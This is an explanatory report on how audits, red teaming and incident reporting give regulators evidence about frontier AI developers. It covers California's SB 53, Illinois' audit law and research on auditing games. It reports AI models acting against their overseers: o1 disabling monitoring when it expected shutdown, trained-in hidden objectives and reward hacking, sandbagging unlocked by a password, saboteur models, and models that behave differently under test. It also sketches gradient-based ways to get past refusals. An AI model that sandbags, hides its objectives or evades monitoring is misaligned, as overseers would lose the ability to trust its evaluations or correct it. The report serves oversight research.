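# Third-party audits, adversarial testing and adverse event reporting as sources of evidence for frontier AI regulation

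## The evidence regulators lack and three ways to produce it

Frontier AI regulation is a new body of law that applies to the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that train them. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws, and the European Union's AI Act covers similar models. Officials who apply these laws need to know what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and what harm it has done. They can rarely find this out for themselves, because the companies hold the models, the test results and the records of use.

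Regulators can get some of this information in three ways. In a third-party audit, outsiders examine a company's claims, systems or practices, with access to non-public material. In adversarial testing, also called red teaming, people deliberately try to make a model or its safeguards fail. Adverse event reporting collects accounts of events in which an AI system caused harm or could have.

### Which companies and which dangers

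The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which inspired the laws in New York and Illinois, has the most convenient definitions. It defines a foundation model as one with broad training data, general-purpose output and the capacity to adapt to many different tasks. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 elementary arithmetic operations, such as multiplications. Ten thousand machines, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need about four months to do that many. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can exceed the threshold by continuing to train a model it already has.

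Anyone who has begun a training run of that intended size is already a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers have heavier duties, mainly to publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, where the company explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks.

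The California Legislature defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of three things: give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that anyone could find in similar form without a foundation model, lawful federal government activity, and harm done in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it.

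This is narrower than it may look. If a model helped criminals run 100,000 separate frauds of $20,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion. Yet on a plain reading no single incident would come near the threshold, and the criminals' involvement would probably put the case outside the list anyway.

Training compute is also a crude stand-in for danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, notes that fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring compute and that developers can estimate it before training starts. But algorithms improve, so a given level of performance takes less compute over time, and developers now get much of their gain from letting a model compute for longer when it answers. Training compute also doesn't show how many people will use the model, or for what. If lawmakers use compute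 at all, the report advises, they should use it as an easy first filter for companies that deserve a closer look.

The same report cautioned against sorting developers by ordinary measures of company size, since a small firm such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek can build a very influential model. SB 53 still sorts developers partly by revenue, so a company with modest revenue and a dangerous model would escape the heavier duties. The Legislature conceded in the bill's findings that smaller developers may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and it told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The European Union's default threshold is ten times lower than SB 53's, at 10^25 operations, and its regulator may also weigh other criteria.

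### What outsiders cannot see and what nobody knows

Much of the missing evidence already exists inside the companies. The Foundation Model Transparency Index graded 14 major developers in 2024 on what they made public. Bommasani and colleagues cite its average scores of 31% for openness about how developers reduce risks and 15% for openness about what happens once a model is in use. Those grades are two years old, and SB 53 has since made some disclosures compulsory, but companies still have an incentive to withhold information. In 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. The company patched the problem but, as Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) complain in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, never published an account of the technical and institutional choices that had led to it, which other developers could have learned from.

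Some facts, however, are missing because nobody has gathered them. A developer that lets anyone download and run its model's weights (the numbers produced by training) cannot easily track who uses the model. Even a developer with full records cannot foresee every use. Someone has to collect this information, because more disclosure would not supply it.

Lawmakers meanwhile face what Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call an "evidence dilemma": rules made too early can entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Compute thresholds are an example of the first danger, since American and European officials based them on training compute shortly before the computing used to run models became a main source of progress. The California report's example of the second is the early internet. Researchers had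 been warning about its security flaws for years by 1988, when a graduate student's self-copying program compromised between 5% and 10% of all connected machines within a day. A court convicted the student, but the flaws remained, and by the time the network had gone commercial they were too deeply built in to remove.

The dilemma has become more acute since SB 53 passed. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, observes that there are now documented cases of risks that used to be hypothetical. Models have found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

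### Evidence as a reason to wait

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, saying the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Around the same time Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers argued in an online article that governments should require strong evidence of risks before adopting "highly committal" policy.

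Casper and colleagues answered both in February 2025. They accept that evidence matters, but argue that demands for more of it have been used to delay action on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Robust evidence tying smoking to lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, including a 1954 study that found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. According to the California report, tobacco manufacturers paid that same year for public statements that stressed uncertainty, while research they funded privately confirmed the harm. The first federal rule came in 1966 and required a single line of warning on the packet. Casper and colleagues also print three pleas for more evidence with the subject blacked out and invite the reader to guess the source. The pleas are hard to tell apart, though they come from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper against action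 on climate, and a 2024 letter by members of Congress about SB 1047.

The available evidence is also a skewed sample, even if nobody acts in bad faith. Companies choose what to disclose. Researchers study the harms they can measure in a laboratory, where open prejudice in a model's answers is easier to catch than subtle bias in its word associations. Many AI researchers take money from the industry, and Casper and colleagues add that five of the seventeen authors had commercial affiliations that the article did not list. A record without disasters also proves little about rare ones. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it broke up on the tenth.

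Several people who commented on a draft of the California report thought the tobacco comparison was unfair, because AI companies publish safety reports and invite outside testers, which cigarette makers did not. The report disclaims any suggestion that the two industries have the same motives, and that seems right. But the comparison only requires that the seller knows more about its product than the public does and is harmed when bad news comes out, and both conditions hold for AI developers.

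Casper and colleagues then distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Thin evidence can justify postponing a ban but not a label, because the label provides the evidence. "Our first regulatory goal must be producing evidence," they write, and they list 15 measures to do this, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments and incident reporting. They also defend compute thresholds on these grounds. If developers that cross a threshold only have to register, a badly set threshold means a little unnecessary paperwork for some company.

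They answer two objections. The first is that the requirements would burden developers. They reply that the leading companies have already promised to do the most demanding items on the list. The second is that information gathered today will justify heavier rules tomorrow. They reply that it may, but only if lawmakers find it persuasive, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information. They also note that lawyers routinely warn companies against writing down known dangers, because an opponent in court can obtain the documents. Without a duty to document risks, the companies most careful about legal exposure therefore keep the fewest records of them.

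The reply works better for some of the 15 measures than for others. Registration is a small burden, but an independent assessment requires giving outsiders access to sensitive systems and finding people competent to judge them. A company's promise to adopt a measure is also little evidence of how burdensome that measure is. Still, the basic asymmetry between the label and the ban remains.

Bommasani's own position had moved closer to this by the summer. He and nineteen co-authors published a paper in *Science* in July 2025. In an interview about it, Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), he says its key idea is that policymakers should get credible evidence produced, so that a lack of it does not paralyse them. Policy can get companies to disclose how they reduce risks, and give them reasons to let outsiders test models before release and to publish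 the results, along with how much time and access the testers had. It can also protect researchers who test in good faith. The paper also asks governments to help sort and combine the evidence, since a flood of papers, company reports and news stories is of little use to officials who cannot tell which to believe. Bommasani grants in the interview that the desire for evidence has stymied governance in the past.

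The two camps therefore more or less agree on the first round of laws. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), AI researchers likewise ask governments for "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" from frontier developers. The open question is how much evidence should suffice for the next round of laws, which would set the substantive rules.

### Trust but verify

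The California report summed up this agreement as "trust but verify". It argues that developers should supply most of the information because they understand their technology better than anyone else, but that outsiders must be able to check it. Newsom asked for the report in the month he vetoed SB 1047, and its three leaders, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, delivered it in June 2025. The report does not endorse any bill.

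For the second half the report leans on the oil industry. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, while the company publicly treated such projections as speculative. An outside assessor with access to that work could have put it in front of policymakers decades earlier. Bommasani and colleagues see three advantages in outside evaluators of AI: there are thousands of them, they come from more varied backgrounds than a company's staff, and they have no commercial tie to the developer. (Auditors whom the developer pays do not obviously have the third.)

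SB 53 became law that September, and its findings cite the working group behind the report. Ziosi and colleagues say its approach empowers government bodies to check what companies claim, but ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group, objects that the law provides no systematic way to do so and that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. The law's text mostly supports ARI's objection. A large developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but the law does not require it to give them access. Illinois has since gone further and will require yearly audits from 2028.

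*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, defends the lighter approach. It calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

### What each instrument can see

The three instruments provide evidence about different things. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that its model will not help anyone make a pathogen more dangerous. An auditor checks whether the company ran the tests it promised and acted on the results. An adversarial tester tries to get that help from the model. A reporting system is for cases where a real user has got it or nearly has.

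| | Third-party audit | Adversarial testing | Adverse event reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it acts | At intervals, or continuously where assessors work inside the company | Mostly before release, and again when the model changes | After an event |
| What it can see | Internal records, test results and staff, sometimes the model's internals | How a model behaves under deliberate pressure | Harm and near misses in real use |
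| Who holds the raw data | The developer, which grants access | Whoever runs the test: the developer, a contractor, a government institute or an independent researcher | Developers and users; the authority receives their account |
| Typical blind spot | Dangers that the law or framework under audit does not mention | Failures that no tester thought to try, and models that behave differently under test | Events that nobody noticed, or that nobody chose to report |

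An audit's value depends on what the auditor checks. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether a developer did what a law or its own framework requires, and a developer can pass an audit against its own framework even if that framework requires very little.

Adversarial testing typically measures how often a model fails under contrived conditions. The California report cites a 2024 test in which OpenAI's model o1 was led to believe that it was being monitored and that pursuing its goal would get it shut down. The model tried to disable the monitoring 5% of the time. This result shows that the behaviour is possible, but not how often it occurs in ordinary use, where users rarely create such conditions.

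Before a reporting system can produce evidence, its designers must decide which events count, what a report must contain, who must or may file one, and who can read it. California's SB 53, for instance, requires developers to report what it calls critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A major advantage of reporting is that nobody has to predict the harm, though someone may already have suffered it by the time a report is filed.

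Company employees are another source of evidence and a check on the others. In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, Brundage sorts the evidence about a developer's conduct into what the company discloses, what outsiders assess and what whistleblowers reveal. He reasons that the better the law protects whistleblowers, the more their silence suggests there is no flagrant violation to report.

The instruments have different blind spots, so one is a poor replacement for another. The California report overlooks this when it suggests that a developer which tests thoroughly before release and publishes a summary might be exempted from mandatory incident reporting. The exemption is presumably meant to reward testing. But Bengio and colleagues find that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A regulator may therefore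 most need incident reports from a developer whose test summary shows no problems.

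## What an audit of a frontier AI developer examines

An audit is an organised way for outsiders to check a developer's claims, such as a published test summary that shows no problems. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of how one should run in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They write that auditing as rigorous as they envisage did not yet exist at the end of 2025, though a few assessments had reached the lowest of their proposed levels. Much of the procedure is therefore still a plan, which they and others have adapted from practices in finance, aviation and computer security.

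### One claim, followed through an audit

Larkfield, an invented developer, states in its frontier AI framework that its safeguards block at least 99% of requests for help in making a pathogen more dangerous. It has trained its model to refuse such requests, and it runs a classifier, a smaller model that checks every request and answer and blocks the ones it flags.

The auditor and Larkfield first agree on a contract that specifies which risk and products the audit covers, what access and how much time the auditor gets, and who may publish what. Larkfield proposes its public chat app. The auditor also wants the version that Larkfield sells to drug companies, which has a more permissive classifier. The choice of products matters because a company can pass an audit by steering the auditor towards the ones that keep the promise. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep the right to widen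 the scope if their findings warrant it.

Next the auditor breaks the promise into statements that are each either true or false. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, describe this as translating a framework into controls and then checking whether each control is in place. It is also possible to use the framework as written, which is cheaper, but "99% of requests" leaves open which requests. For Larkfield the list might read:

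- Larkfield has a written definition of the requests it means to block.
- It tested the safeguards before release, and they blocked at least 99%.
- Someone with the power to delay the release saw the result first.
- Users get the same safeguards that Larkfield tested.
- Staff receive a warning if the blocking rate later falls.

The auditor writes down the criteria for passing before seeing any results, so that the auditor cannot adjust them to fit the results. Scientists register their study plans in advance for the same reason.

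Homewood and colleagues divide the evidence into four kinds: structural information about how a company means to govern itself, procedural information about how it implements those intentions, operational information about what people do in practice, and technical information from the models and infrastructure. At Larkfield, an organisation chart shows that the head of safety approves releases. An internal report, which she signed before the release, records 2,000 test requests, all of them single messages in English. Twelve got a harmful answer, so the safeguards blocked 99.4%. In an interview, an engineer says his team made the classifier less strict after vaccine researchers complained about false alarms. The change log shows that the team did this nine days after the test.

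The auditor now has a good reason to test the current version. It reruns 500 of Larkfield's own requests and 15 get through, so the blocking rate has dropped to 97%. It then writes 400 new requests, some in other languages and some spread over several innocent-looking messages. Of these, 48 get through, a blocking rate of 88%. When it switches the classifier off, the model alone refuses only about two thirds of the new requests.

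The auditor concludes that Larkfield defined the requests, ran the test it had promised and showed the result to the right person. But the auditor also finds that users no longer get the safeguards Larkfield tested, and that nobody noticed the drop. These findings concern compliance. Whether a 99% rate limits the risk enough is a question of what Homewood and colleagues call adequacy. If people made 10,000 such requests a year, a 99% rate would still let 100 through.

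Larkfield receives a draft report and may correct factual errors, and its objections go into the record. Brundage and colleagues want the final report to state the scope and any exclusions, the level of assurance, the conclusions, the reasoning and the recommendations. The board, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full text, while the public would get a summary that the auditor attests is fair. Brundage and colleagues also expect that companies may fix problems before publication. That is good for safety, but the public summary could then describe the repaired product without saying how long the fault had lasted, which a regulator would want to know.

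It is less clear what should follow a bad result. Homewood and colleagues list options ranging from no delay to delaying certain actions, such as a release, until the company complies in every area. Even the most demanding approach they suggest would delay those actions only until the company complies in key areas.

### The model, the system and the company

The Larkfield audit covered the model, the deployed system around it and the company's practices. An audit that covers only one of these can mislead readers even if its findings are accurate.

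Tests of the model alone would have produced the refusal rate of two thirds, which understates the safety of a product with a working classifier. Such tests can also overstate safety, because a model that refuses a dangerous question in a chat may still help when other software splits the task into small steps, gives the model tools and lets it work for a long time.

An audit of the deployed system tests what users get, including the classifier, the developer's standing instructions to the model, the model's tools and the monitoring. But developers run many systems at once, such as older and newer versions, variants for particular customers, and internal tools with broader permissions than any public product. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for cases where an auditor examines the best-behaved system and readers assume the result holds for the rest. Strong safeguards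 on a public product are also poor evidence that the model's weights are secure on the developer's servers, and a thief who copied the weights could run the model without any classifier. At least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen.

An audit of the company's practices examines who makes decisions, what information they have and what pressure they are under. This can uncover risks in models that no outsider has tested, and at Larkfield it showed why the classifier had changed. However, an auditor who read only the company's documents would have found an approved test with a score of 99.4%, without learning how well the safeguards work when a request is in French.

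Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should mainly assess the company as a whole, examining its models and systems, computing hardware and governance together. Hardware is included because a large unannounced training run still uses many machines, and gaps in a company's account of its computing may point to such a run. However, reaching a conclusion about a whole company takes much more access and time than reaching one about a single product.

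### Four levels of assurance

An auditor's conclusion deserves more confidence if the auditor saw a lot and took little on trust. Brundage and colleagues use this principle to define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The dates in the last column are estimates they made in January 2026.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
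| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks on one system; queries to several versions, with classifiers on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Gaps between paperwork and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Already, with early pilots |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to model internals; test logs, decision records, interviews across departments | Sloppiness; cherry-picked test results; broken policies in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
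| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, relevant staff and safety-related messages; automated monitoring | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; independent teams, surprise inspections, tamper-evident logs and hardware checks | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

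At AAL-1, Larkfield's auditor would probably have measured the lower blocking rate but not found the reason, because interviews at that level mostly concern the company's structure and reporting lines. An AAL-2 auditor would have had access to the engineers and the decision records. At AAL-3, automated monitoring should have raised an alarm soon after the change. AAL-4 is for checking a suspicion that Larkfield secretly runs a second copy of the model without safeguards. Brundage and colleagues compare AAL-4 to the verification of arms control treaties, and think the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with shared safety standards.

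The important difference is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, an auditor can catch mistakes and negligence but is unlikely to catch fraud, so a regulator who relies on a favourable report at either level is still assuming that the company was honest.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. One of the first audits they place at AAL-1 is a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, of Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year, but they stress that these are loose guesses. The dates for the two higher levels deserve even less weight, because the paper describes AAL-3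 as at least very difficult today and AAL-4 as infeasible.

### What access lets an auditor find

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses terms from software testing to describe an auditor's access to an AI model. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and read outputs, as an ordinary user does. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including the weights, the activations (numbers the model computes while it processes an input) and the gradients (which show how small changes would alter the output), and it lets the auditor train the model further. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

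Larkfield's auditor could find different things with each kind of access. With black-box access, it has to guess which rewordings will get past the safeguards. With gradients, it can use a program to calculate which changes to the wording make a refusal less likely, and repeat this until one works. If the auditor may also train the model, it can check whether a little extra training removes the refusals but leaves usable knowledge about pathogens, as someone who stole the weights might discover. But none of this access would reveal that Larkfield had tested only single messages in English, which the auditor could learn only from the documents.

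In early 2024, as far as the public knew, developers gave outside auditors little more than black-box access. Some companies wanted to keep access that limited. In 2021, while the European Union was drafting its AI Act, Google told it that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input and output audits.

Casper and colleagues argued that being able only to query a model was not enough for an audit. Auditors can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter. They easily miss rare failures such as a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. They also cannot examine a filter separately from the model behind it. And a developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. Casper and colleagues concluded that auditors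 should always disclose what access they had, and that closer scrutiny needs deeper access.

mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post by someone whose company does such audits, disagreed with Casper and colleagues, describing their paper as what happens when academics write about work that mostly goes on outside academia. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) made a more measured case for black-box access, arguing that the results reflect how a system would behave in practice, that the method works whatever is inside the system, and that the access carries less risk than deeper forms. But it also called black-box access the minimum for an informative audit and examined when auditors need more, so its position is closer to that of Casper and colleagues than it first appears.

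Two years later, practice had changed only a little. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that some evaluators now see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and get more time than before. But access remained inconsistent and usually lasted only days. Apollo Research, a company that evaluates models, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues treat time and information as forms of access because an evaluator in a hurry cannot design new tests or rerun odd results, which can lead to false alarms as well as missed dangers.

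The labels are also used inconsistently. Brundage and colleagues include the model's output scores, which can be converted to probabilities, in black-box access at AAL-1, whereas Casper and colleagues would call that grey-box access. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor could see and do.

### Experiments with planted flaws

Researchers have begun to use auditing games to test whether deeper access helps auditors find more flaws, which is partly an empirical question. One team deliberately trains a flaw into a model, and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. Because the organisers know what the flaw is, they can score the auditors, which nobody can do in a real audit.

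In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a model a hidden objective of reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the scoring that developers use to train a model, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Three of four human teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The game included no models without a hidden objective, so it did not measure how often auditors would wrongly report one.

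People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a July 2025 rerun with AI agents as the auditors. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and many agents pooling their findings found it 42% of the time. Tools for looking inside the model and a search engine for its training data were key to success, and both require much more than black-box access. The researchers had developed their agents on this game, so the percentages may overstate how well the agents would do on a new one.

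The auditors did much worse in the game described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), which the UK AI Security Institute ran with outside partners. Sandbagging is when a model hides its abilities during a test. Two of the five models performed badly unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the opposing team could give them distracting quirks, such as a fondness for double negatives.

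The auditors spent 160 person-hours, about a week's work for four people, and classified only one model correctly, a sandbagger. They missed another sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three sound models as sandbaggers. Reading transcripts misled them because the models' quirks looked suspicious. Detectors that read the models' activations did better and identified a sandbagger, but the quirks also triggered them.

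The auditors then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models. Training on one correct worked example from the same kind of task restored the sandbaggers' full performance. This exposed the sandbagger they had missed, but some models that were not sandbagging also improved with training, and the auditors' final score was two out of five, slightly below what guessing would average. Taylor and colleagues point out that the opposing team built the models to beat the auditors, as a malicious developer might, and that accidental sandbagging could be easier to spot. Because the study had one team of auditors and so few models, its scores can't be used as error rates for other audits.

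Auditors at Anthropic had easier targets, because the saboteurs were not trained to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and added two that were not saboteurs. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human researcher then classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's own summaries and scores were enough to identify only one saboteur. It had recorded clear examples for the other two, including statements that they meant to do harm, but averages over thousands of conversations obscured them. The researcher found these examples by reading the conversations with the worst scores. For now, this kind of audit needs a person, and it has been shown to work only against saboteurs that don't try to hide.

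*AuditBench* is the broadest comparison of tools. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or flattery of the user. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, then made up to ten guesses. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That was a black-box tool in which a second AI model writes many varied text fragments and the model under audit continues them outside the usual chat format.

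White-box tools did worse than the best black-box tools. They helped somewhat with the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but on average they slightly worsened results for models with stronger training against confession. In the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and had that stronger training, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. This was partly because the auditing agent, which ran on the fairly small Claude Haiku 4.5, often failed to use a tool or followed false leads from it. A stronger agent or an experienced person might do better with the same access.

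These results support Casper and colleagues only in part. Looking inside a model did not reliably beat questioning it, though the best questioning methods in *AuditBench* needed control over the raw text that enters the model, which a chat app does not offer. In the sandbagging game, the most effective method required permission to train the model. Which methods work seems to depend on how the flaw got into the model, and the auditor of a real model does not know that, which is a good reason to give auditors several kinds of access. The games also cover only one part of an audit, since the players searched for flaws in models and did not have to find out whether another team at the company had, for example, loosened a classifier.

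### Secrets, staff and later changes

Developers have good reasons to limit auditors' access. An auditor who can train a model, or who has a version that never refuses requests, has something criminals would want. An expert can work out a model's size even from the probabilities it assigns to the next word. Auditors who serve several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, they report, an Amazon Web Services insider noticed a misconfiguration during a compliance review and later used it to access Capital One's banking data.

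The main remedy is to let auditors analyze the model through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access and say it permits every white-box technique except copying. Companies can protect documents by using supervised reading rooms, monitored laptops and temporary accounts, and by dividing the material among several auditors. Auditors must also keep their questions secret, because a developer that sees them could train its model to pass.

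Sealed computing environments can protect both the developer and the auditor. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. Larger models will need more efficient versions, so for now audits have to rely mainly on the reading rooms and contracts.

Auditors who receive documents but cannot talk to staff can also miss problems that the documents don't show. Larkfield's paperwork was in order, and the facts about the classifier came out only in conversation. Homewood and colleagues note that employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have not reported to their own management, but also that they may censor themselves. Brundage and colleagues therefore want interviews with people in safety, security, policy and product teams, and protected channels for whistleblowers. To catch selective disclosure, auditors can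 pick logs at random and compare public documents with private ones. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

Even full access does not help much if the company could have edited the records. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes that systems seal records as they create them and that an outside witness keep a digital fingerprint, so that any later change can be detected. It adds that a sealed record may still be incomplete. If a program stops reading a file halfway through, the result can be validly sealed but is evidence only about the first half. Each important record should therefore state whether the observation finished, what it covers and what it leaves out. At Larkfield, this note would have said that the record covered only single messages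 in English.

Finally, models change after the audit. A developer can swap a classifier, add a tool or rewrite the standing instructions in a day, so an audit's conclusion may no longer be true a month later. Brundage and colleagues propose that every conclusion state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapse or go back for review when one of them changes. Auditors would thoroughly check slow-changing matters like governance once or twice a year and conduct a new review after a release or serious incident, while software would monitor the settings that change from day to day. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee, could also notice changes as they happen.

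Under such a scheme Larkfield's certificate would have lapsed on the ninth day. The scheme needs a threshold for how large a change must be before it counts, and there is no agreement on one yet. Outsiders may also fail to notice the change. Researchers can use a model's answers to detect that a developer has altered its weights, but they have done little work on whether they can detect a loosened classifier in the same way.

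## Laws that require audits and what earlier ones produced

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require audits of developers like Larkfield, when its governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The first audits under it are more than a year away. But New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023, and the largest online platforms in the European Union have published yearly audits since 2024. Those audits also began without settled methods, as the Illinois audits will, and their results give some idea of what to expect.

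### What Illinois will require

The Illinois act applies to large frontier developers, which it defines by the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53. Each developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this a "compliance audit" with no analog in California or New York law.

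The auditor has to check compliance with one section of the act. That section requires a large developer to publish a frontier AI framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including how it decides whether a model's capabilities are dangerous, what it does if they are, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about following its framework. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in a different section, so on a strict reading the auditor need not check whether the developer reported the incidents it should have.

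The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act. It may forbid copying, restrict note-taking, require the auditor to read the materials on its premises, and impose confidentiality. "Materials" certainly covers documents and test records. But the act does not mention access to the model or interviews with staff. Larkfield's auditor needed both of these to discover that engineers had loosened the classifier and to learn how this had affected the blocking rate.

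Auditors must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. They must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the fee may not depend on the result.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. It must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real power. It must also list the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and explain their method and the kinds of information they reviewed. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must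 publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

The developer redacts the audit report itself. It may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. State officials can ask to see the report, but the act entitles them only to a redacted version. However, another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from public records requests, so the drafters seem to have expected officials to have some.

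A developer that skips the audit, fails to publish the report, makes a false statement the law forbids or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. If the federal government adopts equivalent rules, including third-party audits, the state can let developers comply with those instead.

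### A clean audit for a weak framework

Suppose Larkfield, which promised a blocking rate of at least 99%, has a competitor, Pellworth, which promised only to test its safeguards before each release and have a vice-president review the result. In Pellworth's test, the safeguards block 60% of the dangerous requests. The vice-president reads the result and signs, and the model goes on sale. An auditor in Illinois who found the test record and the signature would have to report that Pellworth had followed its framework. Larkfield would get a report of a material deviation, even though its safeguards still blocked 88% of its auditor's hardest requests.

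Compliance audits check whether a company kept its own promises, so Larkfield gets the worse report despite having the better safeguards. The main objection to these audits is that a company that promises little can keep its promises and still sell a dangerous model. They also give Larkfield a motive to promise less next year, which the act allows if the company publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

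However, audits make published frameworks more informative. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. Without an audit, nobody outside Larkfield can tell whether its 99% means anything, so readers have reason to give it little weight, and Pellworth loses little by being vague. Once auditors have confirmed that both companies do what they wrote, a customer or legislator can compare the two documents and see that Pellworth has committed to almost nothing.

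Verification also makes it easier to punish lies. The act excuses a developer's false statements if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. If an auditor had just reported to a developer that its blocking rate had fallen, the developer would struggle to use that excuse for continuing to advertise the old figure.

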